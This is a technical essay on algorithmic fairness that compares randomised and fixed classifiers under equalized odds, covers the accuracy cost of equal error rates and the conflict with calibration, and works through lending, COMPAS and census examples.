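
Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows, then some rule based only on score and group is as good as any rule that satisfies equalized odds, including rules that use all the features. Their proof relies on a random draw. It replaces any rule that uses all the features with one that takes an applicant's score and group, draws at random the features of someone with the same score and group, and applies the original rule to those features. The replacement has the same error rates in every group because the score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment.

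Real scores fall short of this ideal, and yes-or-no answers fall much further short. Tang and Zhang prove that a randomised classifier trained from the start to satisfy equalized odds does at least as well as one made by adjusting the answers of the most accurate unconstrained classifier.

### A lottery over trained classifiers

All the rules so far change a finished model's outputs and require each applicant's group at the time of the decision. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs the group only during training. It trains many fixed classifiers, then picks one at random for each applicant's decision.

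The expected error rates of such a lottery are weighted averages of the classifiers' own rates, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. The difficulty is finding classifiers whose gaps cancel without losing more accuracy than necessary. The method does this in rounds:

1. It expresses equalized odds as a list of inequalities. For each group and each true outcome, the approval rate may be neither higher nor lower than the rate for everyone with that outcome by more than a tolerance. Two groups make eight inequalities.
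2. It attaches a penalty to each inequality. The total cost of a lottery is its error rate plus, for each inequality, the penalty multiplied by the amount by which the lottery exceeds the tolerance.
3. It trains the classifier that has the lowest total cost under the current penalties.
4. It raises the penalties on the inequalities that this classifier breaks. The penalties grow exponentially with the accumulated violations, up to a fixed limit on their sum.
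5. It returns to step 3 with the new penalties. After each round, it forms a lottery that gives every classifier trained so far an equal chance, and it stops when neither a different lottery nor different penalties would change the total cost by more than a set margin.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player picks classifiers to lower the total cost and the other sets penalties to raise it. The desired lottery is the equilibrium of this game. At an exact equilibrium, all the classifiers in the lottery have the same total cost, although their error rates in the two groups may differ.

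Step 3 can use any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, because the penalties only change how much each training example counts. Suppose the classifiers in the lending example have so far approved too few of B's repayers, and the inequality for this has a penalty of 0.1 while the others have none. The formula lowers the cost of approving a repayer from B by 0.3 and raises the cost of approving one from A by 0.2. Refusing a repayer costs 1 in either group. In the next round, a repayer from B therefore counts as 1.3 examples and a repayer from A as 0.8.

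The equality holds in expectation, and Agarwal and colleagues bound how far the rates can differ from the target on new data. For most families of classifiers, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples that share a group and an outcome. A group with few repayers in the training data therefore has a weaker guarantee for its true positive rate. The tolerance limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so the rates of two groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of infosheets on bias mitigation methods, notes this for the version in IBM's AIF360 toolkit.

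Tang and Zhang tried the lottery on the second car example, using simulated samples of 500 people. They compared it with a method that produces a fixed classifier, tuned to make the gap in error rates as small as possible. Over ten runs, the gap averaged 34 percentage points for the fixed classifier and 3 for the lottery, at nearly the same accuracy.

To use a lottery over classifiers, the bank has to store every model in it, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as less feasible for very large models. Agarwal and colleagues offer an alternative that trains one classifier for each penalty setting in a grid and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Without the lottery, the result may be less accurate or leave a modest gap in error rates between groups. The method also becomes impractical with more groups, because equalized odds needs a two-dimensional grid for two groups and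 a six-dimensional one for four.

### Recent methods

Randomised post-processing is still a standard tool. For example, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses it to equalize error rates before turning to the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions. Jiang and Dobriban's method searches directly over error rates rather than thresholds, and restricts each group's rates to the region that mixed thresholds can reach.

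Other work extends these methods to more than two possible predictions. A lender might predict whether each applicant will repay on time, repay late or default. Equalized odds then requires the chance of each prediction, given each true outcome, to be the same in every group, so there are nine rates per group instead of four. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) shows that finding the best randomised adjustment for each group is still a linear program when the number of possible predictions is finite.

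Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, go further and let the adjustment depend on all of a person's features. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they attach a penalty to each fairness constraint. They prove that under the right penalties, the best randomised classifier draws only between options that tie, meaning they have the same expected loss plus penalties. This explains why the bank had a choice of thresholds for group A. Equalized odds requires A's rates to lie below its ROC curve, which is optimal only if the penalties make approval and refusal tie for every applicant in A. The bank could then apply the draw to many different bands of applicants without increasing its expected loss.

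Chzhen and colleagues replace exact ties with a smooth formula. Their method first estimates each person's outcome probabilities from labelled data, then adjusts the penalties using data that need not be labelled. Finally, it gives each option a probability proportional to exp(−β × (loss + penalties)), so that options with a lower total are more likely. A larger β makes the decisions less random. With exact estimates and the best penalties, the formula's error rate exceeds that of the best rule meeting the constraints by at most log(number of options)/β, which is 0.7 percentage points for two options and β = 100. The theory requires a tolerance above zero because it assumes that some rule satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

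Related methods often avoid random draws by assuming that the data are continuous, which usually makes exact ties too rare to matter. Chzhen and colleagues don't make this assumption, and argue that the randomness in their method becomes negligible when β is large. That is plausible when few people are close to a tie, but it can't be true of group A if the rule knows each applicant's group and A's ROC curve is well above B's. Within group A, the chance of approval depends only on the applicant's estimated probability of repaying, and moves in one direction as that probability rises. If nearly everyone's chance were close to 0 or 1, the rule would be almost the same as a fixed threshold, and A's true and false positive rates would lie close to its ROC curve. Equalized odds with a small tolerance requires them to lie well below that curve, so the draw must decide the outcome for a substantial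 share of A's applicants, however large β is.

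## What equal error rates cost in accuracy

People who argue about the price of equalized odds often run together four different comparisons:

- an unconstrained rule against one with equal error rates
- a fixed rule with equal error rates against a randomised one
- exact equality against a tolerance
- adjusting a finished model against training a new one under the constraint.

Equal error rates can reduce accuracy much more when random draws are not allowed. In the lending example, they lower the bank's accuracy by 5 percentage points if it may use random draws and by 25 if it may not.

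### Unconstrained and equal

The table shows the best the bank can do if it knows only each applicant's group and the model's yes-or-no answer, and if both kinds of mistake count equally.

| Rule | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 200 | 300 | 75% |
| Equal error rates, with random draws | 300 | 300 | 70% |
| Equal error rates, fixed rule | 400 or 600 | 600 or 400 | 50% |

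With random draws, the bank makes 100 more mistakes in group A. It refuses 180 of A's repayers instead of 120 and approves 120 of A's defaulters instead of 80. In group B it makes 300 mistakes before and after, so nobody in B gets a more accurate decision. Philosophers call this levelling down. A later section discusses a moral objection to equal error rates based on it.

The bank loses 5 points of accuracy because it has to move group A to B's error rates, not because it uses random draws. For given group sizes and base rates, a rule's accuracy depends only on its true and false positive rates in each group. Any rule that approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups is right 70% of the time, however it picks them.

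For the same reason, even a small group can cause a large loss of accuracy. Suppose group B had only 100 applicants, with the same base rate and error rates as before. The bank would still have to worsen its decisions for A's 1,000 applicants to match B's error rates, and its overall accuracy would fall from 79% to 70%. The loss is nearly twice as large as before, although B now makes up only an eleventh of the applicants. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives the bank a strong reason to predict better for B. If the model became as accurate for B as it is for A, the bank could stop randomising its decisions and be right 80% of the time in both groups.

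Their 2016 study of American credit scores measured how much profit a lender would lose under several fairness requirements. They worked out the most profitable rule under each requirement for the lender described earlier, who needs an 82% chance that an applicant won't default. They compared the results with the profit of a lender who sets the most profitable threshold separately for each of four racial groups.

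| Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost this lender 19.8% of its profit, almost three times the 7.2% that equal opportunity cost. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers, and under equal opportunity the lender could still use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds prevents this because it requires defaulters in every group to get loans at the same rate. Equalized odds also made the lender more cautious, so borrowers of every race who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

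These percentages measure profit rather than accuracy, and they depend on what counts as a default. The researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a particular new loan. At the score where 18% of people defaulted on some account, only about 2% of new loans ended in default. The researchers chose the more common event because it makes the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see. The figures are therefore better evidence of why the requirements reduce profit by different amounts than of how much a lender would lose today.

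### Fixed and randomised

Allowing random draws can never lower the best accuracy available under a fairness constraint. The proof takes three steps:

1. A fixed classifier is a randomised classifier whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.
2. Every fixed classifier that satisfies the constraint is therefore also on the list of randomised classifiers that satisfy it.
3. The best item on a list is at least as good as the best item on any part of that list.

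Agarwal and Deshpande use this argument, which holds for any constraint and any way of weighing mistakes. It doesn't show how large the gain from randomising is, and there may be none. Randomising can improve accuracy only when a constraint rules out the most accurate fixed rule. To see why, suppose a type of applicant repays with probability p and the bank approves that type with probability h. The expected share of correct decisions is hp + (1 − h)(1 − p). This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which the bank can get without a constraint by always approving or always refusing that type.

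Agarwal and Deshpande's demographic parity example, described earlier, shows how large the gain can be. In it, the bank can't tell the first group's members apart, though three quarters would repay, and half of the equally large second group have an even chance of repaying while the rest would all default. Both groups must have the same approval rate r. The bank does best to approve the most promising people first within each group, and its share of wrong decisions is then:

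1/2 − r/4 if r is at most 1/2

1/4 + r/4 if r is at least 1/2

As r rises from 0 to 1/2, each new approval is right three times out of four in the first group and half the time in the second, so the total number of mistakes falls. Above 1/2, the remaining people in the second group have no chance of repaying, so every further approval there is a mistake and the total rises.

The error rate is lowest, at 3/8, when r = 1/2, which requires a random draw. A fixed rule can satisfy parity only at r = 0 and r = 1, where the error rate is highest, at 1/2. With no constraint, the bank would get a quarter of its decisions wrong. Demographic parity therefore adds 12.5 percentage points of error, and also requiring a fixed rule adds another 12.5.

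This gain is not available under equalized odds. Because everyone in the first group looks alike, the bank can't give that group's repayers a better chance of a loan than its defaulters. The group's true and false positive rates must therefore be equal, and equalized odds requires the same two rates for the second group. Half the population would repay, so every such rule gets half its decisions wrong, whether or not it uses a random draw.

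Agarwal and Deshpande's theorems also treat one constraint at a time: equal approval rates, equal false positive rates or equal true positive rates. Under any one of these, the best randomised rule needs a random draw for at most one type of applicant in each group. If the data divide people into many small types, a fixed rule comes very close to the same accuracy. Equalized odds requires both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. As the previous section explained, the best rule may then have to use a draw for a large share of the group that the model predicts better.

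Detailed data can also reduce the accuracy a fixed rule loses under equalized odds. In the lending example, the bank's accuracy falls to 50% because it sees only each applicant's group and a yes or no. If it could sort applicants by account number to imitate the random draw, as described earlier, a fixed rule would be right about 70% of the time.

In Tang and Zhang's 2022 simulation with car ownership, described earlier, the randomised classifier left a far smaller gap in error rates than the fixed one. The randomised classifier was right 54% of the time and the fixed one 55%, but accuracy varied by 2 or 3 points between runs, so this difference means little. An ordinary logistic regression was right 71% of the time, but it approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

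The two classifiers came from different published methods with different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the random draw. Equalized odds also allows accuracy above 54%. In this population, the best randomised rule that satisfies it is right 60% of the time, while a fixed rule with exactly equal error rates is right 50% of the time. To reach 60%, the bank must favour car owners in one group and people without cars in the other. A logistic regression that only adds an effect for group to an effect for car ownership can't do this, and the best lottery over such models is right about 57% of the time. Some of the missing accuracy is therefore due to the type of model, and a richer model would remove that limit.

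In a more recent test, fixed rules were about as accurate as randomised ones. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* compares two randomised methods with their fixed versions on four real datasets, which makes eight pairs. The accuracies within each pair differed by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the fixed version was more accurate in six pairs. This is compatible with the proof above because the fixed versions were slightly less fair in seven pairs, by up to 1.1 points. But the constraint was demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, and the researchers had set their randomised classifiers to be nearly deterministic. The results are encouraging for equalising approval rates with a fixed rule, but they give little reason to expect the same for equalized odds.

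### Exact equality and a tolerance

Suppose a regulator lets the bank's true and false positive rates differ between groups by up to a set number of percentage points. The best the bank can do in the lending example is:

| Largest gap allowed | Best fixed rule | Best randomised rule | Decisions in A reversed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 70% | about 167 |
| 5 points | 50% | 72.5% | about 83 |
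| 10 points | 75% | 75% | none |

With a 5-point tolerance, the bank keeps the model's decisions for group B and gives group A a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% by reversing a random twelfth of the model's decisions for A. That is half as many reversals as exact equality requires. Group A now has 250 wrong decisions, and B still has 300. Each point of tolerance prevents 10 wrong decisions, all in group A, and raises the bank's overall accuracy by half a percentage point.

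Under a fixed rule, raising the tolerance does not improve accuracy until the tolerance reaches 10 points, when accuracy jumps by 25 points. The random draw therefore helps the bank most when the tolerance is just below 10 points. If a regulator banned draws, the bank would have to approve everybody or refuse everybody at a tolerance of 9 points, but the ban would change nothing at 10.

With real scores, the trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates is usually smoother because each group has many possible thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, showed how to find the best rule for any tolerance with a linear program. The program chooses a pair of error rates for each group from the region that the group's score can reach, and limits the distance between the pairs to the tolerance. In one of their examples, exact equality requires random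 draws, but a tolerance of 5 points does not, because each group can use a threshold that puts its error rates on the edge of its region, and those rates are close enough together.

Whether a tolerance of 5 points is enough depends on how far apart the groups' error rates start. Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model for predicting household income from census data had a gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups. The gap was 16 points when they kept only the white and black samples. Reducing either gap to 5 points would require large changes.

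### Adjusting a finished model and training a new one

The bank in the lending example adjusts the answers of an already trained model. It could instead train a new model with equal error rates as part of the objective. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows with a small example that the two approaches can give very different results.

In a loan example with illustrative numbers, half of all applicants would repay. Group 1 contains 90% of the repayers, and group 0 contains 90% of the defaulters. The bank also knows who has a steady job, which is true of 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group.

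| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Most accurate rule | Most accurate rule with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, steady job | 97% | approve | approve |
| Group 1, no steady job | 69% | approve | refuse |
| Group 0, steady job | 31% | refuse | approve |
| Group 0, no steady job | 3% | refuse | refuse |

The most accurate rule approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It is right 90% of the time and ignores jobs. Its answers reveal only the applicant's group, so any rule the bank makes by adjusting them to equalise error rates is right 50% of the time. A bank that had aimed for equal error rates from the start would have approved everyone with a steady job and been right 80% of the time. That rule uses no randomness, and randomising the first rule's answers cannot recover the job information they leave out.

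The failure comes from reducing the model's output to a yes or no. If the bank had kept the probabilities in the table, it could have set a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0. These thresholds approve exactly the people with steady jobs. Hardt and colleagues' optimality result from the previous section implies that adjustment always works this well when the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows.

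Adjusting yes-or-no answers carries no such guarantee, and it can't beat constrained training. A bank that adjusts answers must give the same chance of approval to everyone in a group who got the same answer. Among the people in group A whom the model rejected, for example, those who would repay get the same chance as those who would default. A bank that trains under the constraint can use the features again to give the repayers among them a better chance. Tang and Zhang's Theorem 7 shows that adjustment can reach exactly the error rates that constrained training could reach under this extra restriction, which can only remove options.

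In Tang and Zhang's car example, the most accurate unconstrained rule is right 70% of the time, adjusting its answers gives 50%, and training under the constraint can give 60%. They point out that this does not contradict the optimality result, which concerns probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

Even a score is not always enough to avoid guessing. Woodworth and colleagues also consider models that can use only limited information. If the bank in their example wants a single-feature model, perhaps for simplicity, the most accurate feature is the applicant's group. Everyone in group 1 then scores 90% and everyone in group 0 scores 10%. These scores are correct as group averages, but they don't distinguish between applicants in the same group, so adjustment again leads to guessing. A single-feature model trained for equal error rates would use the job instead. The same problem can arise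 when the training objective rewards only scores that fall on the right side of the threshold, because such training doesn't encourage accurate probability estimates.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the constraint has to be part of training. They propose a method that trains a classifier under an approximate constraint on part of the data, then uses the rest to adjust its answers and reduce the remaining gap. This method makes the best possible use of limited data, up to a constant factor. But they also prove that training a classifier under equalized odds is computationally intractable in general. They make training practical by replacing equalized odds with a weaker condition that restricts only second moments (quantities such as variances and correlations).

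How much this matters in practice depends on how close real scores come to the true probabilities. For each group and each true outcome, Hardt and colleagues compare the share of people above a threshold under the real score with the share under the ideal one. Their bound uses d, the largest difference at any threshold. If the loss from a single mistake is at most 1, adjusting the real score gives an expected loss at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best possible rule with equal error rates. If d is 1 percentage point, the expected loss is at most about 0.028 higher. The bound only compares rules that satisfy equalized odds, and the best of them may still be much less accurate than the unconstrained model.

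### Which approach wins on real data

By 2023, researchers had published hundreds of methods meant to improve on simple adjustment. Cruz and Hardt argued that two mistakes had distorted comparisons between these methods and adjustment. Researchers often compared the accuracy of adjustment at exactly equal error rates with the accuracy of methods that left a gap between the rates. They also compared methods that started from different models, so a method could look better at fairness only because its starting model was better.

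Tang and Zhang compared several methods using logistic regression on real datasets about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit. Adjustment left the smallest gap between groups but did not have the lowest error rate. These results don't show which method is better, because a method that leaves a larger gap has more room to be accurate.

Cruz and Hardt made models comparable with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained under a fairness constraint, keep its scores, and choose new thresholds for each group that maximise accuracy without the constraint. The resulting accuracy shows how good the scores are. They can then adjust the same scores to any tolerance and compare methods at equal levels of fairness.

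Cruz and Hardt's main experiment used five tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the protected groups were the four largest racial groups. For each task, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The fairness methods included the lottery over trained classifiers from the previous section. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, adjusted it to a range of tolerances in steps of one percentage point, and tested it on held-out data.

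On all five tasks and at every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat the other models, within the margin of error. The result held with only two racial groups and on data from a medical survey. The experiments covered 11,000 trained models in total. The lottery method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

This is strong evidence for adjusting scores on tabular data (data in rows and columns). It fits the theory, because the best models in the study all used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and probably gives scores close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt accept that Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples are valid, but report that nothing like them arose in their own data. Hardt helped to invent the adjustment method being tested, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results, so others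 can check the comparison.

Constrained training may still be useful, since on three of the five census tasks a fairness method had helped to produce the model with the best scores. Adjustment then equalised the error rates. It therefore makes sense to start from the most accurate scores available, whatever method produced them. This advice applies only where the decision maker may use each person's group when setting thresholds, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

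### More groups and more classes

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* reports measurements from 2026 on labelling photographs of celebrities with combinations of attributes, such as whether the person is smiling and has a big nose. The groups are also combinations, based on whether the person is young, male and black-haired, and the methods do not use a person's group when making a decision. The researchers set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for equalized odds and compared an ordinary model with one trained under the constraint and one adjusted after training. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the remaining gap in percentage points.

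| Groups and classes | Ordinary model | Trained under the constraint | Adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4 classes | 75.8%, gap 14.6 | 75.2%, gap 5.9 | 75.2%, gap 5.6 |
| 4 groups, 8 classes | 63.5%, gap 43.7 | 58.5%, gap 9.1 | 60.9%, gap 8.3 |
| 8 groups, 16 classes | 56.3%, gap 71.4 | 48.9%, gap 34.8 | 46.4%, gap 26.0 |

Cutting the gap in error rates by more than half lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point when there were two groups. With eight groups, accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points, and the methods still missed the 5-point target by a wide margin. Meeting it would presumably have lowered accuracy further.

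The geometry predicts part of this increase. Adding a group can shrink, but never enlarge, the region of error rates that all groups can reach, and each extra class adds more rates that must match. The experiment increased the number of groups and the number of classes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

These results are consistent with Cruz and Hardt's, although the data and methods differ. With four groups, adjustment gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap than constrained training. With eight, constrained training was 2.5 points more accurate but left a gap almost 9 points larger, so neither method was clearly better. In further tests on exam and income data, the researchers trained a model under the constraint and then adjusted it. This combination usually performed between the two methods used alone.

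Both studies also found cases in which a fairness constraint raised accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, equalized odds did so on a standard dataset for predicting income. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods beat ordinary gradient boosting on test data, and suggested that the methods' extra computation may be one reason. A constraint can't raise the highest accuracy possible for a population, because the best unconstrained rule is at least as accurate as any constrained one. So when accuracy rises in an experiment, the ordinary model was not the best available, and the bank could have improved it without a fairness requirement.

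## Calibrated probabilities and withheld information

Equalising error rates can also distort the probabilities a model produces. This matters little to a bank that uses its model only for yes-or-no decisions, but judges and doctors often receive a number and decide how to act on it. They need the number to be calibrated, so that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in every group. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can be calibrated in both groups and also satisfy probabilistic equalized odds, even with random draws.

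### Why users want calibration within each group

A score can be accurate for a population as a whole but inaccurate for every group in it. Suppose 200 defendants, 100 from each of two groups, have a score of 0.6, and 120 of them reoffend. The score matches the overall rate of 60%. But if 70 of the 120 come from one group and 50 from the other, defendants with that score have a 70% risk in the first group and a 50% risk in the second.

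A judge who knows this has a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race. Kleinberg and colleagues and Pleiss and colleagues both give this as the main argument for calibration within groups. Calibration in each group removes that statistical reason, because once the judge knows a defendant's score, the defendant's group adds no information about risk. Pleiss and colleagues admit that a prejudiced judge could still misread the scores.

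Calibration also lets a user apply one threshold to everybody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a physician who treats every patient above a certain risk. If the same score meant different risks for men and women, the physician would treat some patients too early and others too late.

### Why calibration conflicts with equalized odds

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated in both groups and have equal generalized error rates only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly. Pleiss and colleagues gave a geometric proof.

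In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of positives. Take 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.4, so that 400 are positive and the scores total 400. A perfect score would give all of this to the positives, 1 each. Suppose the 600 negatives instead average 0.30, which makes 180 in total. Only 220 is left for the 400 positives, who average 0.55 and so fall short of 1 by 0.45 each, or 180 in total. Whatever the negatives receive, the positives lose. With m for the base rate, this gives:

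(1 − m) × generalized false positive rate = m × generalized false negative rate

If the generalized false negative rate is plotted against the generalized false positive rate, all calibrated classifiers for the group therefore lie on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − m)/m, so the two rates rise and fall together. The perfect classifier is at the origin. At the other end of the line is the calibrated classifier with the highest error rates, which gives everyone the base rate m and so has a false positive rate of m and a false negative rate of 1 − m.

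Each group has its own line, with a slope of 1.5 for a base rate of 0.4 and a slope of 1 for a base rate of 0.5. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. Both lines pass through the origin and their slopes differ, so they meet only there, and only perfect classifiers can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds.

Randomisation does not avoid the impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues, because their proof explicitly covers rules that divide people with identical features among several scores at random.

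A somewhat weaker form of calibration would not help either, since the proof uses only the fact that each group's average score equals its base rate. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, credit Stewart and colleagues with showing that the conflict remains even if the averages differ from the base rates, as long as they differ by the same amount in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

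### Equalising one cost

Pleiss and colleagues keep calibration and give up part of equalized odds. Their relaxation requires both groups to have the same cost, a weighted sum of the two generalized error rates. The weights can't be negative and may differ between groups. Putting all the weight on one rate equalises that rate alone.

Their Algorithm 1 assumes that nobody can improve the existing calibrated scores, so the only way to equalise the cost is to raise it for the group that has the lower one:

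1. Measure the cost in each group. The group with the lower cost is the better-served one.
2. Work out what the better-served group's cost would be if everyone in it received the group's base rate.
3. Set α = (worse-served group's cost − better-served group's cost) / (cost from step 2 − better-served group's cost).
4. For each person in the better-served group, replace the score with the base rate with probability α, and otherwise leave it alone.

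The new scores are still calibrated. The people whose scores are replaced are a random sample of the group, so the share of positives among them is the base rate, which is their new score. Those who keep their scores are a random sample of the people at each score, so their scores stay calibrated. The group's cost changes linearly with α, from its old value at α = 0 to the value in step 2 at α = 1.

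Suppose group 1 has a base rate of 0.4 and group 2 has a base rate of 0.5, and the aim is to equalise false negatives. Group 2 has the lower generalized false negative rate, at 35% compared with 45% for group 1. Giving everyone in group 2 a score of 0.5 would raise its rate to 50%, so α = (0.45 − 0.35)/(0.50 − 0.35) = 2/3.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized false negative rate | 45% | 35% | 45% |
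| Generalized false positive rate | 30% | 35% | 45% |

Two thirds of group 2 now have a score that depends only on their group. The gap in false negatives has closed, but the gap in false positives has grown from 5 to 15 points, because both of group 2's rates had to rise together.

If the method equalised false positives instead, group 1 would be the better-served group, with a false-positive rate of 30% against the other group's 35%. The method would then replace half of group 1's scores with 0.4, and the gap in false negatives would grow from 10 points to 17.5. Pleiss and colleagues prove that equalising a second, different cost as well is impossible unless both classifiers are perfect.

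Elzayn and Goldin's *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an exact formula for this kind of trade, for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. The formula adds up the gaps between groups in calibration and in average scores among positives and among negatives, giving more weight to gaps where both groups have many members. The total equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If the two groups in the table are equally large, withholding scores raises this total by 14%, from about 0.0179 to 0.0205, because it makes the predictions less accurate. In the paper's tests on COMPAS and three other datasets, methods that reduced one kind of gap, including a version of Algorithm 1, tended to increase another.

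Equal average scores don't guarantee equal decisions, and Algorithm 1 can widen the gap. Suppose half of group 1 originally scored 0.645 and half 0.155, while half of group 2 scored 0.774 and half 0.226. If calibrated, these scores give the error rates in the table. A bank that approves everyone above 0.6 would approve 81% of group 1's repayers and 77% of group 2's before the adjustment. Afterwards, everyone in group 2 whose score was withheld has a score of 0.5 and is refused, so only 26% of that group's repayers get a loan. AIF360's *CalibratedEqualizedOdds* implements the method for exactly two groups and also returns yes-or-no labels, which can have the same gap.

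### Three experiments

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets and compared it with adjustments that satisfy equalized odds but ignore calibration.

The first task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The method equalised false negatives between women and men; the reasoning was that a recruiter should not underestimate women's salaries more often than men's. It did this by withholding information about men, which kept the scores calibrated but widened the gap in false positives and raised the overall error.

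The second dataset covered 906 middle-aged people and seniors, compared as two groups, some of whom had a heart condition. Both kinds of mistake do harm, since a false alarm leads to unnecessary care and a missed case delays treatment. The researchers counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the two groups' total error was already almost equal, so the method changed little, and this was the only one of the three cases in which they considered it viable. Even when the weighted totals are equal, one group can get more false alarms and the other more missed cases.

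The third experiment used COMPAS and aimed to equalise generalized false positive rates between black and white defendants. White defendants had the lower rate, so the method had to raise it. But a calibrated score cannot have a generalized false positive rate above the group's base rate, which was about 39% for white defendants. The generalized false positive rate for black defendants was higher than 39%. Even giving every white defendant the base rate as their score would not have closed the gap, so equalising the rates with calibrated scores was infeasible. The equalized odds methods matched the error rates, but their scores were no longer calibrated.

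For a calibrated score, the generalized false positive rate is the base rate multiplied by the share of the variance in outcomes that the score leaves unexplained. The base rate for black defendants was 51%, so the score would have had to explain at least 24% of the variance in reoffending among them to bring their generalized false positive rate down to 39%.

Even in such a case, Algorithm 1 can always equalise the unweighted sum of the two generalized rates, because giving everyone the base rate makes that sum exactly 1 in every group, and no calibrated score does worse. Pleiss and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that calibration is then incompatible with any error-rate constraint. For COMPAS, equalising the sum would achieve little. The false positive rate for black defendants would still be about 1.3 times the rate for white defendants, and ProPublica had complained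 about that gap.

### The authors' objections to their own method

Pleiss and colleagues have reservations about their own algorithm. It equalises costs only by making predictions worse for one group, and they prove that no calibrated method can reach the same equality with fewer errors. It also puts the whole burden on randomly chosen members of the better-served group, which creates inequality within that group. They expect most practitioners to object to this in medicine or criminal justice, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. A later section discusses whether withholding information from people can be justified at all.

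It is easier to avoid burdening people at random than to avoid the loss of accuracy. Reich and Vijaykumar show that replacing several scores with their average keeps the scores calibrated. A bank with finely graded scores could therefore merge neighbouring scores into bands until the cost rose to the required level. Everyone with the same original score would get the same new one, without a random draw, but the group as a whole would lose just as much accuracy.

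Pleiss and colleagues thought the most meaningful way to improve COMPAS would be to use more data or more informative features to make better predictions for black defendants. This would reduce the gap without making anyone else's scores worse.

### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

In a paper first posted in 2020, Reich and Vijaykumar avoid the impossibility result by requiring calibration of the score but equal error rates only of the decisions made from it.

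A decision maker may lose k times as much from a wrong approval as from a wrong refusal. With a calibrated score, their best policy is to approve everyone who scores k/(k + 1) or higher, regardless of group. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%.

Decisions can come from a calibrated score at a given cutoff if and only if, in each group, the share of positives is at least the cutoff among the people approved and below the cutoff among the people refused. This condition is necessary because a calibrated score is right on average for both sets of people. It is sufficient because the designer can use those shares as the scores.

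The lending example passes. Random draws gave both groups a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers among those approved | 420 of 540 (77.8%) | 280 of 460 (60.9%) |
| Repayers among those refused | 180 of 460 (39.1%) | 120 of 540 (22.2%) |

The bank can use the four percentages as calibrated scores, and a cutoff of 50% turns them back into decisions with equal error rates. But the average score among defaulters is 50.7% in group A and 33.8% in group B, so the scores themselves violate probabilistic equalized odds, as the impossibility result implies.

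The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about COMPAS without contradicting each other:

| | Pleiss and colleagues | Reich and Vijaykumar |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | The score | The score |
| Equal across groups | One weighted sum of the score's generalized error rates | The true and false positive rates of decisions at a chosen cutoff |
| May still differ | Each generalized error rate, and error rates at any cutoff | Both generalized error rates, and error rates at other cutoffs |

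Each decision depends only on whether the score is above or below the cutoff. Scores in group A can therefore be higher than those in group B, reflecting A's higher base rate, while the same share of repayers in each group is above the cutoff.

This method also withholds information. In group A, 85.7% of the applicants the original model approved were repayers, as were 27.3% of those it rejected. The new scores of 77.8% and 39.1% are less informative because the bank has moved some applicants from one score to the other at random. In general, Reich and Vijaykumar first choose the equal error rates that pass the test with the lowest loss for the decision maker. A linear program then finds the calibrated score that gives those rates and stays as close as possible to the original. This usually requires assigning some people's new scores at random.

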